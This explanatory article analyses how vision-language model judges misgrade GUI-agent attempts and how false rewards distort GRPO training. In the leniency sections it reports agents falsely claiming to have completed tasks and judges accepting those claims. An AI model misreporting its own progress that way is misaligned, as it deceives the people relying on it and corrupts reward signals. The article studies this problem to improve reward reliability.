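# Precision versus recall of vision-language model judges used as rewards for GUI agent reinforcement learning

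## What do precision and recall mean when a model grades a GUI agent?

A GUI agent is an AI model that carries out instructions on a computer or phone through its graphical user interface (GUI). It receives screenshots and responds with clicks, swipes and typed text. Many papers call it a computer-use agent. Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks and each update to its parameters makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In much recent work, the reward depends on a judge, which is a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text as input). The judge reads the record of an attempt and labels it a success or a failure.

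A judge can accept an attempt that failed, which is a false positive, or reject an attempt that succeeded, which is a false negative. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of successful attempts that the judge accepts, so false negatives lower it. Both are standard measures for classifiers, but agent training complicates them because the agent keeps changing as it learns.

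### One task, from instruction to reward

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment of 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. One task asks the agent to send a given text message to a given phone number. Before each attempt, the environment empties the phone's message database and picks a random phone number and message. The agent then gets the instruction, a screenshot and a list of the elements on the screen, and chooses from a fixed set of actions, such as tapping a point, typing text, scrolling, going back or opening an app. The phone executes the action, the agent gets a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the agent declares the task complete or runs out of steps. The record of the attempt, called a trajectory, contains the screenshots and actions, and often the reasoning the agent wrote at each step.

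AndroidWorld decides whether a task succeeded with a programmatic checker, a hand-written script that tests the state of the device. For the text message, the script searches Android's message database for an entry with the right number and text. The reward is 1 if the entry exists and 0 otherwise. The checker for a drawing task looks for a file in the Pictures folder, and the one for a calendar task looks for the event. None of these checkers use what the agent wrote about its own progress.

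The drawback is that every task needs its own script. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSReward* that such scripts cover only a handful of curated tasks. The scripts also can't grade a previously collected trajectory when there is no live device to inspect. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes state checks and model judges as the two mainstream sources of reward for GUI tasks, and uses a judge because its tasks are too diverse to check the system state for each one. In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent more than 4,000 desktop tasks from screenshots. Writing and debugging a script for each would have defeated the purpose of generating the tasks automatically.

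Their judge instead works from a prompt that tells it to describe what the screen should look like if the task is complete, go through the screenshots one at a time, reason about the final state, and end with a score of 0 or 1. In a sample verdict, the task is to back up the emails in a "Bills" folder of Thunderbird, a mail program, to a folder on Google Drive. Over eight screenshots, the agent selects two emails, opens the "Save As" menu and moves around the file picker. No screenshot shows a save, so the score is 0.

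A vision-language model judge grading the text message task receives only screenshots and can't check the database. If the agent mistypes one digit of the phone number, the last screenshot still shows a sent message with the right wording, and a judge that misses the wrong digit will accept a failed attempt. If the agent sends the message correctly but then returns to the home screen, the last screenshot doesn't show the message, and a judge that relies on that screenshot may reject a successful attempt.

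Researchers check a judge's verdicts against human annotations or programmatic checkers, both of which can be disputed. *MAPLE* (2026), which tests a phone agent on AndroidWorld, warns that a rigid check can reject an agent that reached the goal by a valid but different route, and discusses 13 cases in which the design of the task or the metric causes trouble. Human labels depend on conventions. Sun and colleagues' annotators fail an agent that gives a correct answer without having obtained or verified it through the device. Yang and colleagues' prompt counts a task as failed if the agent completed it along the way but the final state no longer shows it, whereas Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, instruct the simplest of their judges to recognise success in the middle of a trajectory. The same attempt can therefore be a success under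 one rule and a failure under another, so the number of false positives depends on the rule used.

### From reward to update

In this kind of training, the agent gets a single reward for a whole attempt. Yang and colleagues let their desktop agent take up to 15 steps, and *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limits phone attempts to 50, but in both cases the reward is one 0 or 1 at the end. It doesn't indicate which actions helped, so the learning algorithm has to work this out by comparing many attempts.

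Both groups use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it trained a language model on mathematics problems. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and converts each reward into an advantage, the signed weight that the update gives to that attempt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

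An attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. If one attempt in a group of four, the size that Li and colleagues use, earns a reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The rewarded attempt then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. In *DeepSeekMath*, every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. Yang and colleagues do the same for GUI agents, giving every action in a trajectory the trajectory's advantage. They drop groups in which all attempts earn the same reward, since there is nothing to compare. When nearly all attempts earn the same reward, the standard deviation is small, which makes the advantages larger, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

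The rewards in the formula are the judge's verdicts, even when they don't match what happened on the device. A wrong verdict on one attempt changes both that attempt's reward and the group's mean, so it affects every attempt in the group.

### The four possible outcomes

Each attempt either succeeded or failed, and the judge either accepted or rejected it. The four combinations make up what statisticians call a confusion matrix:

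| | Judge accepts (reward 1) | Judge rejects (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempt succeeded** | true positive | false negative |
| **Attempt failed** | false positive | true negative |

"Positive" here means "success", as Wang and colleagues spell out for their benchmark. The measures are ratios of these cells.

- Precision is true positives divided by everything the judge accepted, which is the left-hand column. It answers a question about rewards: of those the agent received, how many had it earned?
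- Recall, also known as the true-positive rate, is true positives divided by all successful attempts, the upper row.
- The false-positive rate is false positives divided by all failed attempts, the lower row.
- Youden's index, J, is recall minus the false-positive rate.

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of false positives. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, while the false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts. A false-positive rate of 20% means that the judge accepts one failed attempt in five, not that one reward in five is false. The share of rewards that are false also depends on how many attempts fail.

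Youden's index (J) measures how well a judge separates successes from failures. It is 1 for a judge that makes no mistakes. A judge that ignores the screenshots and accepts 60% of attempts at random has a recall of 60%, a false-positive rate of 60% and a J of zero. A judge that accepts every attempt also has a J of zero, and its precision equals the share of attempts that succeeded. Its recall is 100%, so high recall alone doesn't show that a judge is good.

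Papers on GUI judges report the same quantities under different names. Sun and colleagues report "success recall", which is recall, and "fail recall", the share of failed attempts that the judge marks as failed, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Their average is balanced accuracy, which equals (1 + J) / 2, where J is Youden's index. Li and colleagues use J itself, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, and call it the preference margin.

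### Precision changes with the agent

Recall looks only at successful attempts and the false-positive rate only at failed ones. Precision mixes the two groups, so it depends on their relative size. Let p be the agent's success rate, the share of its attempts that truly succeed. Out of all attempts, the judge correctly accepts a share of p × recall, and wrongly accepts a share of (1 − p) × false-positive rate. Precision is the correct part of the total:

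precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

This is Bayes' rule. Li and colleagues derive the same expression in an appendix and conclude that precision "depends on the policy base rate", which is the agent's success rate.

For example, a judge with 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate might grade 100 attempts by an agent that succeeds 50% of the time and 100 by an agent that succeeds 10% of the time.

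| | Agent succeeds in 50 of 100 | Agent succeeds in 10 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 45 | 9 |
| Successes rejected | 5 | 1 |
| Failures accepted | 10 | 18 |
| Failures rejected | 40 | 72 |
| Precision | 45 / 55 = 82% | 9 / 27 = 33% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 81% |

The judge is equally good in both columns, with a J of 0.7, and its accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right) is only four points lower for the weaker agent. Yet about four in five of the stronger agent's rewards went to successes, while two thirds of the weaker agent's rewards went to failures. The weaker agent fails more often, so the judge has more chances to reward a failure by mistake.

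The odds that an accepted attempt is a real success equal the odds of success before judging multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. For this judge, that ratio is 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, so even odds become 4.5 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 2. When the agent succeeds in fewer than about 18% of its attempts, most of this judge's rewards go to failed attempts.

When successes are rare, precision depends much more on the false-positive rate than on recall. For the weaker agent, raising the judge's recall from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 33% to 36%. Bringing precision back to 82% with recall still at 90% would require lowering the false-positive rate from 20% to about 2%.

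Success rates vary widely among real agents. Of the agents that Rawles and colleagues tested in 2024, the weakest completed 3.4% of AndroidWorld's tasks and the best 30.6%. The example judge would have a precision of 14% on the weakest agent's attempts and 66% on the best agent's. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reported a system that completes 100% of the tasks. When every attempt succeeds, any judge that accepts at least one has perfect precision, because there are no failures to accept.

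Precision therefore depends on both the judge and the agent. It changes as the agent improves during training, even if the judge stays the same. It also varies within a batch, because GRPO groups attempts by task and some tasks are much harder for the agent than others. If the agent completes a task half the time, an attempt the judge accepts is probably a real success, but the same verdict is much less reliable on a task the agent completes one time in ten.

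Benchmarks for judges usually contain roughly equal numbers of successes and failures. Li and colleagues assembled 700 successes and 709 failures, and 53% of the trajectories of Wang and colleagues are successes. The published precision therefore describes the judge paired with an agent that succeeds about half the time. For any other agent, it is better to put the benchmark's recall and false-positive rate into the formula with that agent's own success rate. This assumes that the new agent's failures are as easy to spot as the benchmark's, which may not be true. For example, a run that stops halfway with an error message on the screen is easier to recognize as a failure than one that looks finished apart from one wrong digit.

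None of these measures is enough to choose a judge for training. A stricter judge that has 70% recall and never accepts a failure has the same Youden's index as the judge above, 0.7. On 100 attempts by an agent that succeeds half the time, both judges make 15 mistakes. The lenient judge rewards ten failures and withholds rewards from five successes, while the strict judge withholds rewards from fifteen successes and rewards no failures. Which judge is better for that agent depends on which kind of mistake harms training more. If both kinds are equally harmful, neither judge is better.

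## How often do judges accept failed attempts?

OSReward, the benchmark that Sun and colleagues released in July 2026, tests 27 vision-language models as judges on 1,019 trajectories from websites, Android phones, and Ubuntu and Windows desktops. On average, the judges accepted about 23% of the failed attempts and rejected about 7% of the successful ones. Individual judges accepted between 8% and 54% of the failures.

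### How OSReward tests a judge

Sun and colleagues collected new trajectories because reused ones often have ambiguous instructions or faulty labels, which can make a correct judge look wrong. Annotators explored the applications and wrote about 1,500 instructions. Other annotators removed the ambiguous or impossible ones, leaving about 800, some of them too open-ended for a script to check. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted these tasks in runs of up to 100 steps. The researchers discarded runs disrupted by outside problems, such as network failures or websites that block bots.

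Three annotators independently read every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning in the remaining 1,128 trajectories, and wrote down a verdict with reasons for each. All three agreed on 75%. Two senior reviewers discussed the other 282 and decided the verdicts. Dropping 109 trajectories with quality problems left 440 successes (43%) and 579 failures.

All 27 judges worked from the same prompt. Each saw the instruction, the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning, with no tools and no access to the device. These are the results for seven of them:

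| Judge | Successes accepted (recall) | Failures accepted (false-positive rate) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 12.2% | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 19.7% | 87.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95.5% | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 7.8% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.1% | 45.1% | 74.0% |

Accuracy hides much of the difference between the judges. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy is less than four points below Claude Opus 4.8's, but it accepts almost twice as many failures. It also accepts more successes, which offsets only about a third of the accuracy it loses by accepting more failures.

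The most accurate judges are expensive. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 with GPT-5.5, so they trained cheaper judges of their own. A team on a small budget is more likely to use a cheaper judge such as Kimi-K2.5 or Qwen3-VL-235B, whose false-positive rates are respectively about two and four times that of Claude Opus 4.8.

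### Leniency bias

Most of these judges have a leniency bias, meaning that they wrongly accept failures more often than they wrongly reject successes. Sun and colleagues counted three wrongly accepted runs for every wrongly rejected one. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. Some of this imbalance arises because the benchmark has more failures than successes. With equal numbers of each, the overall ratio would fall from three to one to about 2.3 to one.

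In two thirds of all the errors, the agent stopped short of the goal and the judge accepted the attempt. In one case, the task required the agent to run the command "git status", but the command never appeared in the terminal. In another, the agent entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the source data on the screen was not zero.

According to the paper, every judge's most common error is accepting an incomplete task. That can't be true of GPT-5.2, whose rates imply that it rejected about 119 successful attempts and accepted only 45 failed ones. The claim may refer to the seven judges whose errors the paper plots. Many of the judge models are lenient, but a few are strict.

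The bias is much stronger on OSReward-Hard, a subset of 284 trajectories. The three annotators had disagreed on most of them, and the share of failures was deliberately raised to 70%. Claude Opus 4.8 was still the most accurate judge, but its accuracy fell to 69.7%, the same as a judge would score by rejecting everything. It accepted 30% of the failures and rejected 30% of the successes. Qwen3-VL-235B accepted 97.5% of the failures and 97.7% of the successes, so its verdicts did almost nothing to separate the two. GPT-5.2 accepted only 23% of the failures but rejected 70% of the successes.

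Since the group chose these trajectories for their difficulty, the rates are far worse than they would be on ordinary attempts. They are more useful for showing which failures judges accept. Judges did worst when the agent had misread the screen or clicked in the wrong place. They caught more of the failures caused by bad planning, which they can often spot in the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Windows was the hardest platform to judge and mobile the easiest.

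### Why judges accept failures

Sun and colleagues think judges rely more on the agent's own account of its work than on the screenshots. They tested this by changing one part of the input at a time and comparing the new verdicts with the old ones.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | falls 7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the reasoning | falls 1.8 points | 11.6% |
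| Show fewer or different screenshots | less than half a point | 5–7% |
| Change nothing, but sample the verdict at random | roughly stable | 6–9% |

Changing the screenshots altered no more verdicts than rerunning the same judge, while removing the text altered about three times as many. Sun and colleagues conclude that a judge this dependent on the agent's account will accept a confident report of success.

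The experiment shows that verdicts depend on the text, but not that the text makes judges lenient. Accuracy fell when the text was missing, so on balance the text helps. Removing the actions, which record what the agent did, lowered accuracy much more than removing the reasoning, where the agent says what it believes it has achieved. A more direct test of leniency would keep the screenshots and actions fixed and change only the agent's closing claim.

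Individual cases support the explanation. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) examined the mistakes of a GPT-4o judge on web tasks. In one case, an agent had to filter a list by a unique ID. After failing several times, it wrote that it had succeeded, although no filter was active. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and accepted the attempt. In another case, the agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge agreed.

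False claims by the agent can't be the whole cause, because judges that never see the agent's reasoning are lenient too. The simplest judge that Wang and colleagues tested on phone tasks sees only the instruction, the actions and up to 48 screenshots. With GPT-5-mini, it accepted 14% of the failures and rejected 5% of the successes. Three of the four other models tested also erred towards acceptance, and the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, erred about equally in both directions.

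Their analysis of the most persistent errors suggests that judges also accept failed attempts because they don't check every condition in the instruction. One task was to find the nearest parking lot, and the judges accepted attempts that opened any parking lot on the map. Another was to create a note with a given name and text. The judges accepted the attempt because both were visible in the editor, but the agent had never saved the file.

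Sun and colleagues also found that the false-positive rate on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks with programmatic checkers, rose from 20% to 37% when attempts went past 16 steps. They attributed this to the judge seeing only the last five screenshots, which may not show whether the earlier parts of the task were done. But on OSReward, giving judges up to 16 screenshots did not consistently help, so missing screenshots may explain only part of the rise. Long attempts may also have more steps where something can go wrong.

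### The same model can be strict or lenient

A judge's false-positive rate depends on its model, its prompt and the evidence it receives. Wang and colleagues show this most clearly, because they tested six judging methods with each of five models on the same benchmark of 931 trajectories. Four agents produced the trajectories on 289 tasks in 59 Android apps. Two to four annotators labelled each trajectory and settled disagreements by discussion. Accuracy across the 30 combinations ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Gemini 3 Flash with the simple method was the most accurate, with 96.3% recall and 87.6% precision.

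GPT-5-mini appears in three of the studies, under very different procedures:

| Procedure for GPT-5-mini | Benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five screenshots, actions and reasoning | OSReward | 93.8% | 19.8% |
| Up to 48 screenshots and actions | Wang and colleagues | 95.1% | 14% |
| List the states the task requires, accept only if the agent reached all of them | Wang and colleagues | 63.8% | 6% |
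| Last two screenshots, with a method adapted from ZeroGUI | Li and colleagues | 2.9% | 0.4% |

The two middle rows use the same trajectories, so the difference between them comes entirely from the method. The last row comes from OGRBench, which Li and colleagues used to test OS-Themis. A recall of 2.9% means the judge rejected nearly everything, which suggests the model and the method were badly matched. Other judges were also strict under this method. Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the most lenient judges on OSReward, accepted only 12% of OGRBench's failures and rejected 29% of its successes. The two benchmarks use different attempts and label sources, so the prompt may not explain all of that change.

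The wording of the prompt alone can have a large effect on how often a judge accepts failed attempts. *CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used several open-weight models to grade 272 desktop trajectories and compared their verdicts with human labels. The trajectories came from seven agents attempting OSWorld tasks. The benchmark excludes tasks that no agent or nearly every agent had solved, as well as attempts of 25 steps or more. The best model, GLM-4.5V-106B, had a recall of 92.8% and a false-positive rate of 29.3% when the prompt asked only whether the task succeeded. When the prompt also asked it to point out redundant steps, find the first error and suggest corrections, recall fell to 77.0% and the false-positive rate to 16.5%. Precision rose from 76.8% to 82.9%, the highest of any single judge in the study. Lin and colleagues explain that the extra questions give the judge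 more reasons to reject an attempt, including minor flaws that don't affect the outcome.

Judge models also make different errors under the same methods. Wang and colleagues looked at trajectories that at least four of five existing methods had misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 such trajectories were successes that the judges had rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 were failures that the judges had accepted. A common reason for the rejections with GPT-5-mini was that the judge relied on the final screenshot. In one case, an agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen, and the judges missed the earlier evidence.

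### How much have judges improved since 2025?

Lù and colleagues report the least favorable results for judges in this literature. They collected 1,302 trajectories from four agents on five sets of web tasks, had experts label them, and tested 12 judges. None reached 70% precision, which means that more than 30% of the attempts each judge accepted had failed. The best judge, which used GPT-4o to read a text description of the final page, had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall.

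Newer models outperform the judges used in both 2025 studies. Lù and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, and Lin and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.5V. GPT-4o came 22nd out of 27 on OSReward. On the phone benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was five points less accurate than Gemini 3 Flash when both used the same simple method. The leaders on OSReward date from April and May 2026, and none of these studies tested their successors.

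Comparing precision across studies overstates progress, because precision also depends on how often the agents succeed. Lù and colleagues' agents succeeded only about 27% of the time, averaged over the three sets of tasks for which the paper gives success rates by expert label. At that rate, the figures for the best GPT-4o judge imply that it accepted only about 13% of failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, with the error rates it showed on OSReward, would reach a precision of about 75% on the same agents, only five points higher than the GPT-4o judge.

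This doesn't mean GPT-4o is nearly as good a judge as Claude Opus 4.8. On OSReward, where both saw the same trajectories, GPT-4o accepted almost three times as many failures as Claude Opus 4.8 did. Comparing judges is fair only when they graded the same attempts, so there is little to learn from comparing a result of "below 70%" on one benchmark with "above 85%" on another.

### How far can the labels be trusted?

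All these error rates depend on the labels being right. People often disagree about whether an attempt succeeded, even when they can see the full record. Pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 83.3% of trajectories in Sun and colleagues' study and 88.4% in Wang and colleagues'. Lù and colleagues report 89.3% agreement, but they had a second person check only one agent on one set of tasks.

If annotators made their mistakes independently, 83.3% agreement would mean that each is right about 91% of the time, close to the best judge's 89.7% on OSReward. The final labels should be better than any one annotator's, since several people read each trajectory and discussed the disputed ones, but some errors remain. When senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates for OSReward-Hard, they found that 18 (about 5%) had the wrong label. Those cases were unusually difficult, so the error rate in the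 rest of the benchmark is probably lower. Even so, a gap of one or two points between two judges is too small to mean much.

The definitions of success also differ on side effects. Lin and colleagues' annotators fail an agent that leaves an unwanted change someone would have to undo. Lù and colleagues record side effects under a separate question, so an agent that buys the right product along with several wrong ones can still count as successful.

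Labels from scripts are consistent and take little work to produce, but they have a different weakness, which is that they repeat every mistake in the scripts. OGRBench has this weakness. Li and colleagues built it from trajectories on five existing test environments, covering Android, Ubuntu, Windows, macOS and the web, and took each label from the environment's own checker.

Some scripted checkers make many errors. Lù and colleagues compared the official checkers for their web tasks with expert labels and found a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%, which means the scripts rejected almost half of the real successes. For example, one task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the script rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name with no other words. The AndroidWorld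 checkers are much more accurate. Wang and colleagues found a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 87.2% on the AndroidWorld part of their benchmark.

When a script rejects a real success and a judge correctly accepts it, the benchmark counts a false positive against the judge. A perfect judge would accept every real success and nothing else, so its measured precision would equal the script's recall, which is 87% for the AndroidWorld checkers and 56% for the web checkers. At 56%, the perfect judge would look worse than most of the judges Lù and colleagues tested.

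Sun and colleagues also compared judges with the scripts of existing benchmarks. The best judges agreed with the scripts on nearly 90% of mobile attempts but disagreed on about a quarter of desktop attempts. In 88% of the disagreements on OSWorld, the judge had accepted an attempt that the script rejected. Sun and colleagues see this as the same leniency they found against human labels, but they acknowledge that the scripts are imperfect and that the judges' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than measured. Without human labels for the disputed attempts, we can't tell how many were really failures, so the case for leniency rests mainly on benchmarks that have human labels.

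### What the error rates mean for a weak agent

An agent at the start of training, or on hard tasks, may succeed far less often than the agents in OSReward did. The precision figures below were calculated by applying Bayes' rule to the recall and false-positive rates in Sun and colleagues' paper, which does not report these precision figures itself. They are for one agent that succeeds in half of its attempts and another that succeeds in a tenth.

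| Judge | Precision at 50% success | Precision at 10% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 69% | 20% |

If an agent succeeded in 10% of its attempts, slightly more than half of the rewards from Claude Opus 4.8 would go to failed attempts. With Qwen3-VL-235B, four in five would. GPT-5.2 would give the smallest share of its rewards to failed attempts despite its lower accuracy, because it accepts the fewest of them. However, it also rejects more than a quarter of the successful attempts.

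None of the 27 judges on OSReward is close to reliable for an agent that succeeds on 10% of its attempts. To reach 90% precision, a judge with the recall of Claude Opus 4.8 could accept only about 1.1% of failed attempts, and the lowest rate among the 27 is 7.8%.

The calculation assumes that the benchmark's error rates apply to the new agent, but there is good evidence that these rates vary between agents. Wang and colleagues' simple judge, running on GPT-5-mini, accepted 37.5% of the failures of an agent also built on GPT-5-mini, but only 10.7% of the other three agents' failures. Judges built on other models showed much of the same gap, so this agent's failures were harder to recognise whichever model was judging. The remaining 11 points or so could be bias towards an agent built on the same model, but that estimate is uncertain because it comes from 56 failed attempts. Across all six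 judging methods, Wang and colleagues found no clear bias of this kind in GPT-5-mini.

The GPT-5-mini agent was also the most successful of the four, so better agents may fail more convincingly. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time and this judge has 95% recall, the judge's precision is 50% at the lower false-positive rate and 22% at the higher one.

A developer can avoid the assumption by checking a sample of the agent's attempts that the judge accepted. The share of real successes in that sample estimates precision without labels for the rejected attempts. With a sample of 100, the estimate is accurate to within about ten percentage points. It applies only to the version of the agent that made those attempts, so the developer needs to repeat the check as training changes the agent.

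## What does a single wrong verdict do to a training update?

The effect of a wrong verdict depends on how the training algorithm uses it. The simplest algorithm, rejection fine-tuning, discards every attempt the judge rejects and trains the agent to imitate the rest. GRPO also learns from rejected attempts, by making them less likely, so a wrong verdict can either reinforce a failed attempt or discourage a successful one.

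### Rejection fine-tuning

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and 200 succeed. A lenient judge with 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate keeps 180 successes and 160 failures. Fine-tuning gives all 340 the same weight, so nearly half of the examples the agent imitates are failures. A strict judge with 70% recall and no false positives keeps 140 successes and no failures.

In this setting, precision is the share of training examples worth imitating, and recall affects only how many there are. Collecting more attempts can make up for low recall but not for low precision. About 290 more attempts would bring the strict judge's collection up to 180 successes, but the lenient judge would keep adding failures at the same rate. Partly for this reason, Lù and colleagues chose precision as their benchmark's main measure and treat recall as a measure of sample efficiency.

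This argument assumes that the missed successes resemble the accepted ones. A judge that relies on the last screenshot may reject every success that ends on the home screen, in which case further attempts will never add that kind of success to the training set. If the agent only completes a certain task that way, the task drops out of training. The remaining examples are still correct, but they cover fewer tasks and ways of completing them.

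GRPO penalises failed attempts, whereas rejection fine-tuning does not, and GRPO gave better results in the maths experiments of *DeepSeekMath*. Yang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning worked better for a GUI agent, which reached 27.2% on a subset of desktop tasks, compared with 24.5% using rejection fine-tuning on fresh attempts. They attribute the gap to the rejected attempts, which help the agent avoid repeating mistakes. But if the agent learns from rejected attempts, it also learns from successful attempts that the judge wrongly rejects.

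### A wrong verdict in a group of eight

With only two possible rewards, GRPO's formula for the advantage reduces to a simple form, which Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, use as their starting point:

advantage of an accepted attempt = √(number rejected / number accepted)

advantage of a rejected attempt = −√(number accepted / number rejected)

Only the two counts matter. A failure that the judge accepts gets exactly the same weight as a real success in the same group. Here is what one mistake does to several groups of eight:

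| What the agent did | Correct advantages | Judge's mistake | Resulting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 failures | all 0 | accepts one failure | +2.65 for that failure, −0.38 for each of the others |
| 1 success, 7 failures | +2.65 for the success, −0.38 for each failure | rejects the success | all 0 |
| 1 success, 7 failures | +2.65 for the success, −0.38 for each failure | accepts one failure | +1.73 for the success and for that failure, −0.58 for each of the others |
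| 4 successes, 4 failures | +1 for each success, −1 for each failure | accepts one failure | +0.77 for each accepted attempt, −1.29 for each rejected one |
| 4 successes, 4 failures | +1 for each success, −1 for each failure | rejects one success | +1.29 for each accepted attempt, −0.77 for each rejected one |
| 8 successes | all 0 | rejects one success | −2.65 for that success, +0.38 for each of the others |

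When all eight attempts in a group fail and the judge correctly rejects them, the update leaves the agent unchanged. If the judge accepts one of them, the update makes that failure more likely and the other seven less likely.

If the judge misses the only success in a group, all the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from that group. The agent loses a push of 2.65 towards a success, which is as large as the push towards a failure in the previous case. Unlike that false positive, though, the missed success doesn't move the agent towards something that doesn't work. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, likewise write that false negatives remove learning signal rather than reward wrong behaviour.

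That description is accurate only if the judge accepts nothing else in the group. If it misses the only success and also accepts a failure, the success gets −0.38 and the failure +2.65. In a group of eight successes, a single missed one gets −2.65, the largest penalty possible in a group of this size. False negatives are therefore the more harmful error for an agent that nearly always succeeds. The damage is limited because the other seven attempts are also successes, and the update makes them more likely. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so this update mainly shifts the agent from one successful way of doing the task to others.

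In the evenly split group, a false positive and a false negative each move the advantage of the misjudged attempt by 1.77 in the wrong direction, so the formula doesn't favour precision over recall. If false positives do more harm, it must be because they are more frequent or because the agent learns more from a positive reward than from a negative one. Yang and colleagues offer the second as a likely explanation, suggesting that positive rewards are more informative and negative ones give less targeted guidance, but they did not test it separately. It is plausible, since an accepted attempt shows the agent what to do, while a rejected one rules out only one of many ways to fail.

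Clipping, which GRPO uses to limit how far training on one batch can change the probability of an action, does little to restrain a lone false positive. Wang, Basu and colleagues point out that clipping applies to the ratio between the new and old probabilities, not to the advantage, so the first update on a batch uses the full advantage. Yang and colleagues make only one update per batch, so clipping never takes effect in their training.

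Dividing by the standard deviation makes a lone accepted attempt count for more. In a group of eight, it gets 2.65 times the weight of a success in an evenly split group. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips this division, reduces the ratio to 1.75. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) compared the two on school maths problems with a correct checker. Dr. GRPO scored 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points higher in two runs, within the variation between repeated runs. The comparison doesn't show whether Dr. GRPO would help more with a judge that makes mistakes.

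### How often does this happen?

If 5% of 1,000 attempts succeed and the judge mislabels 10% of the successes and 10% of the failures, it makes 95 false positives and 5 false negatives. A 10% false-positive rate is slightly lower than the 11.1% of Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge on OSReward.

We can convert the same rates into a share of groups. All the figures in this part are calculated rather than measured, at first under the assumptions that the judge's errors are independent and every task is equally hard.

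- With a 5% success rate, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.95⁸, or 66%.
- With a 10% false-positive rate, the chance that the judge accepts at least one of eight failures is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.
- Multiplying the two gives 38%. In more than a third of all groups, the agent never succeeded and the update reinforces one or more failures.

The opposite problem, a group of eight successes in which the judge rejects at least one, becomes common only when the agent is very good:

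| Agent's success rate | All attempts failed, judge accepted some | All attempts succeeded, judge rejected some |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | almost 0 |
| 20% | 10% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 80% | almost 0 | 10% |
| 95% | almost 0 | 38% |

The table is symmetrical because it uses the same rate for false positives and false negatives. Real judges are usually lenient, accepting failures more often than they reject successes. With the average rates on OSReward, about 23% for false positives and 7% for false negatives, the 38% in the top row becomes 58% and the 38% in the bottom row becomes 29%.

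At very low success rates, false positives can far outnumber true positives. With one of Hou's prompts, a small language model answered correctly 0.08% of the time. Hou calculates that 99.4% of groups of eight would then contain no correct answer, and that a run of 6,400 groups would yield about 40 useful ones. A judge with a 10% false-positive rate would reward only wrong answers in about 3,600 of the other groups.

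Larger groups change the problem but don't remove it. Yang and colleagues use groups of 64. At a 5% success rate, only about 4% of these groups would contain no success. But with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, the judge would accept about three successes and six failures in a typical group. Most of the rewards would still go to failures, although the successes would get some of the positive weight.

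Neither assumption holds exactly. Some tasks are harder than others, which raises the 38%. If the agent succeeded half the time on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, its average success rate would still be 5%, but 90% of groups would contain no success and 51% of all groups would reinforce only failures.

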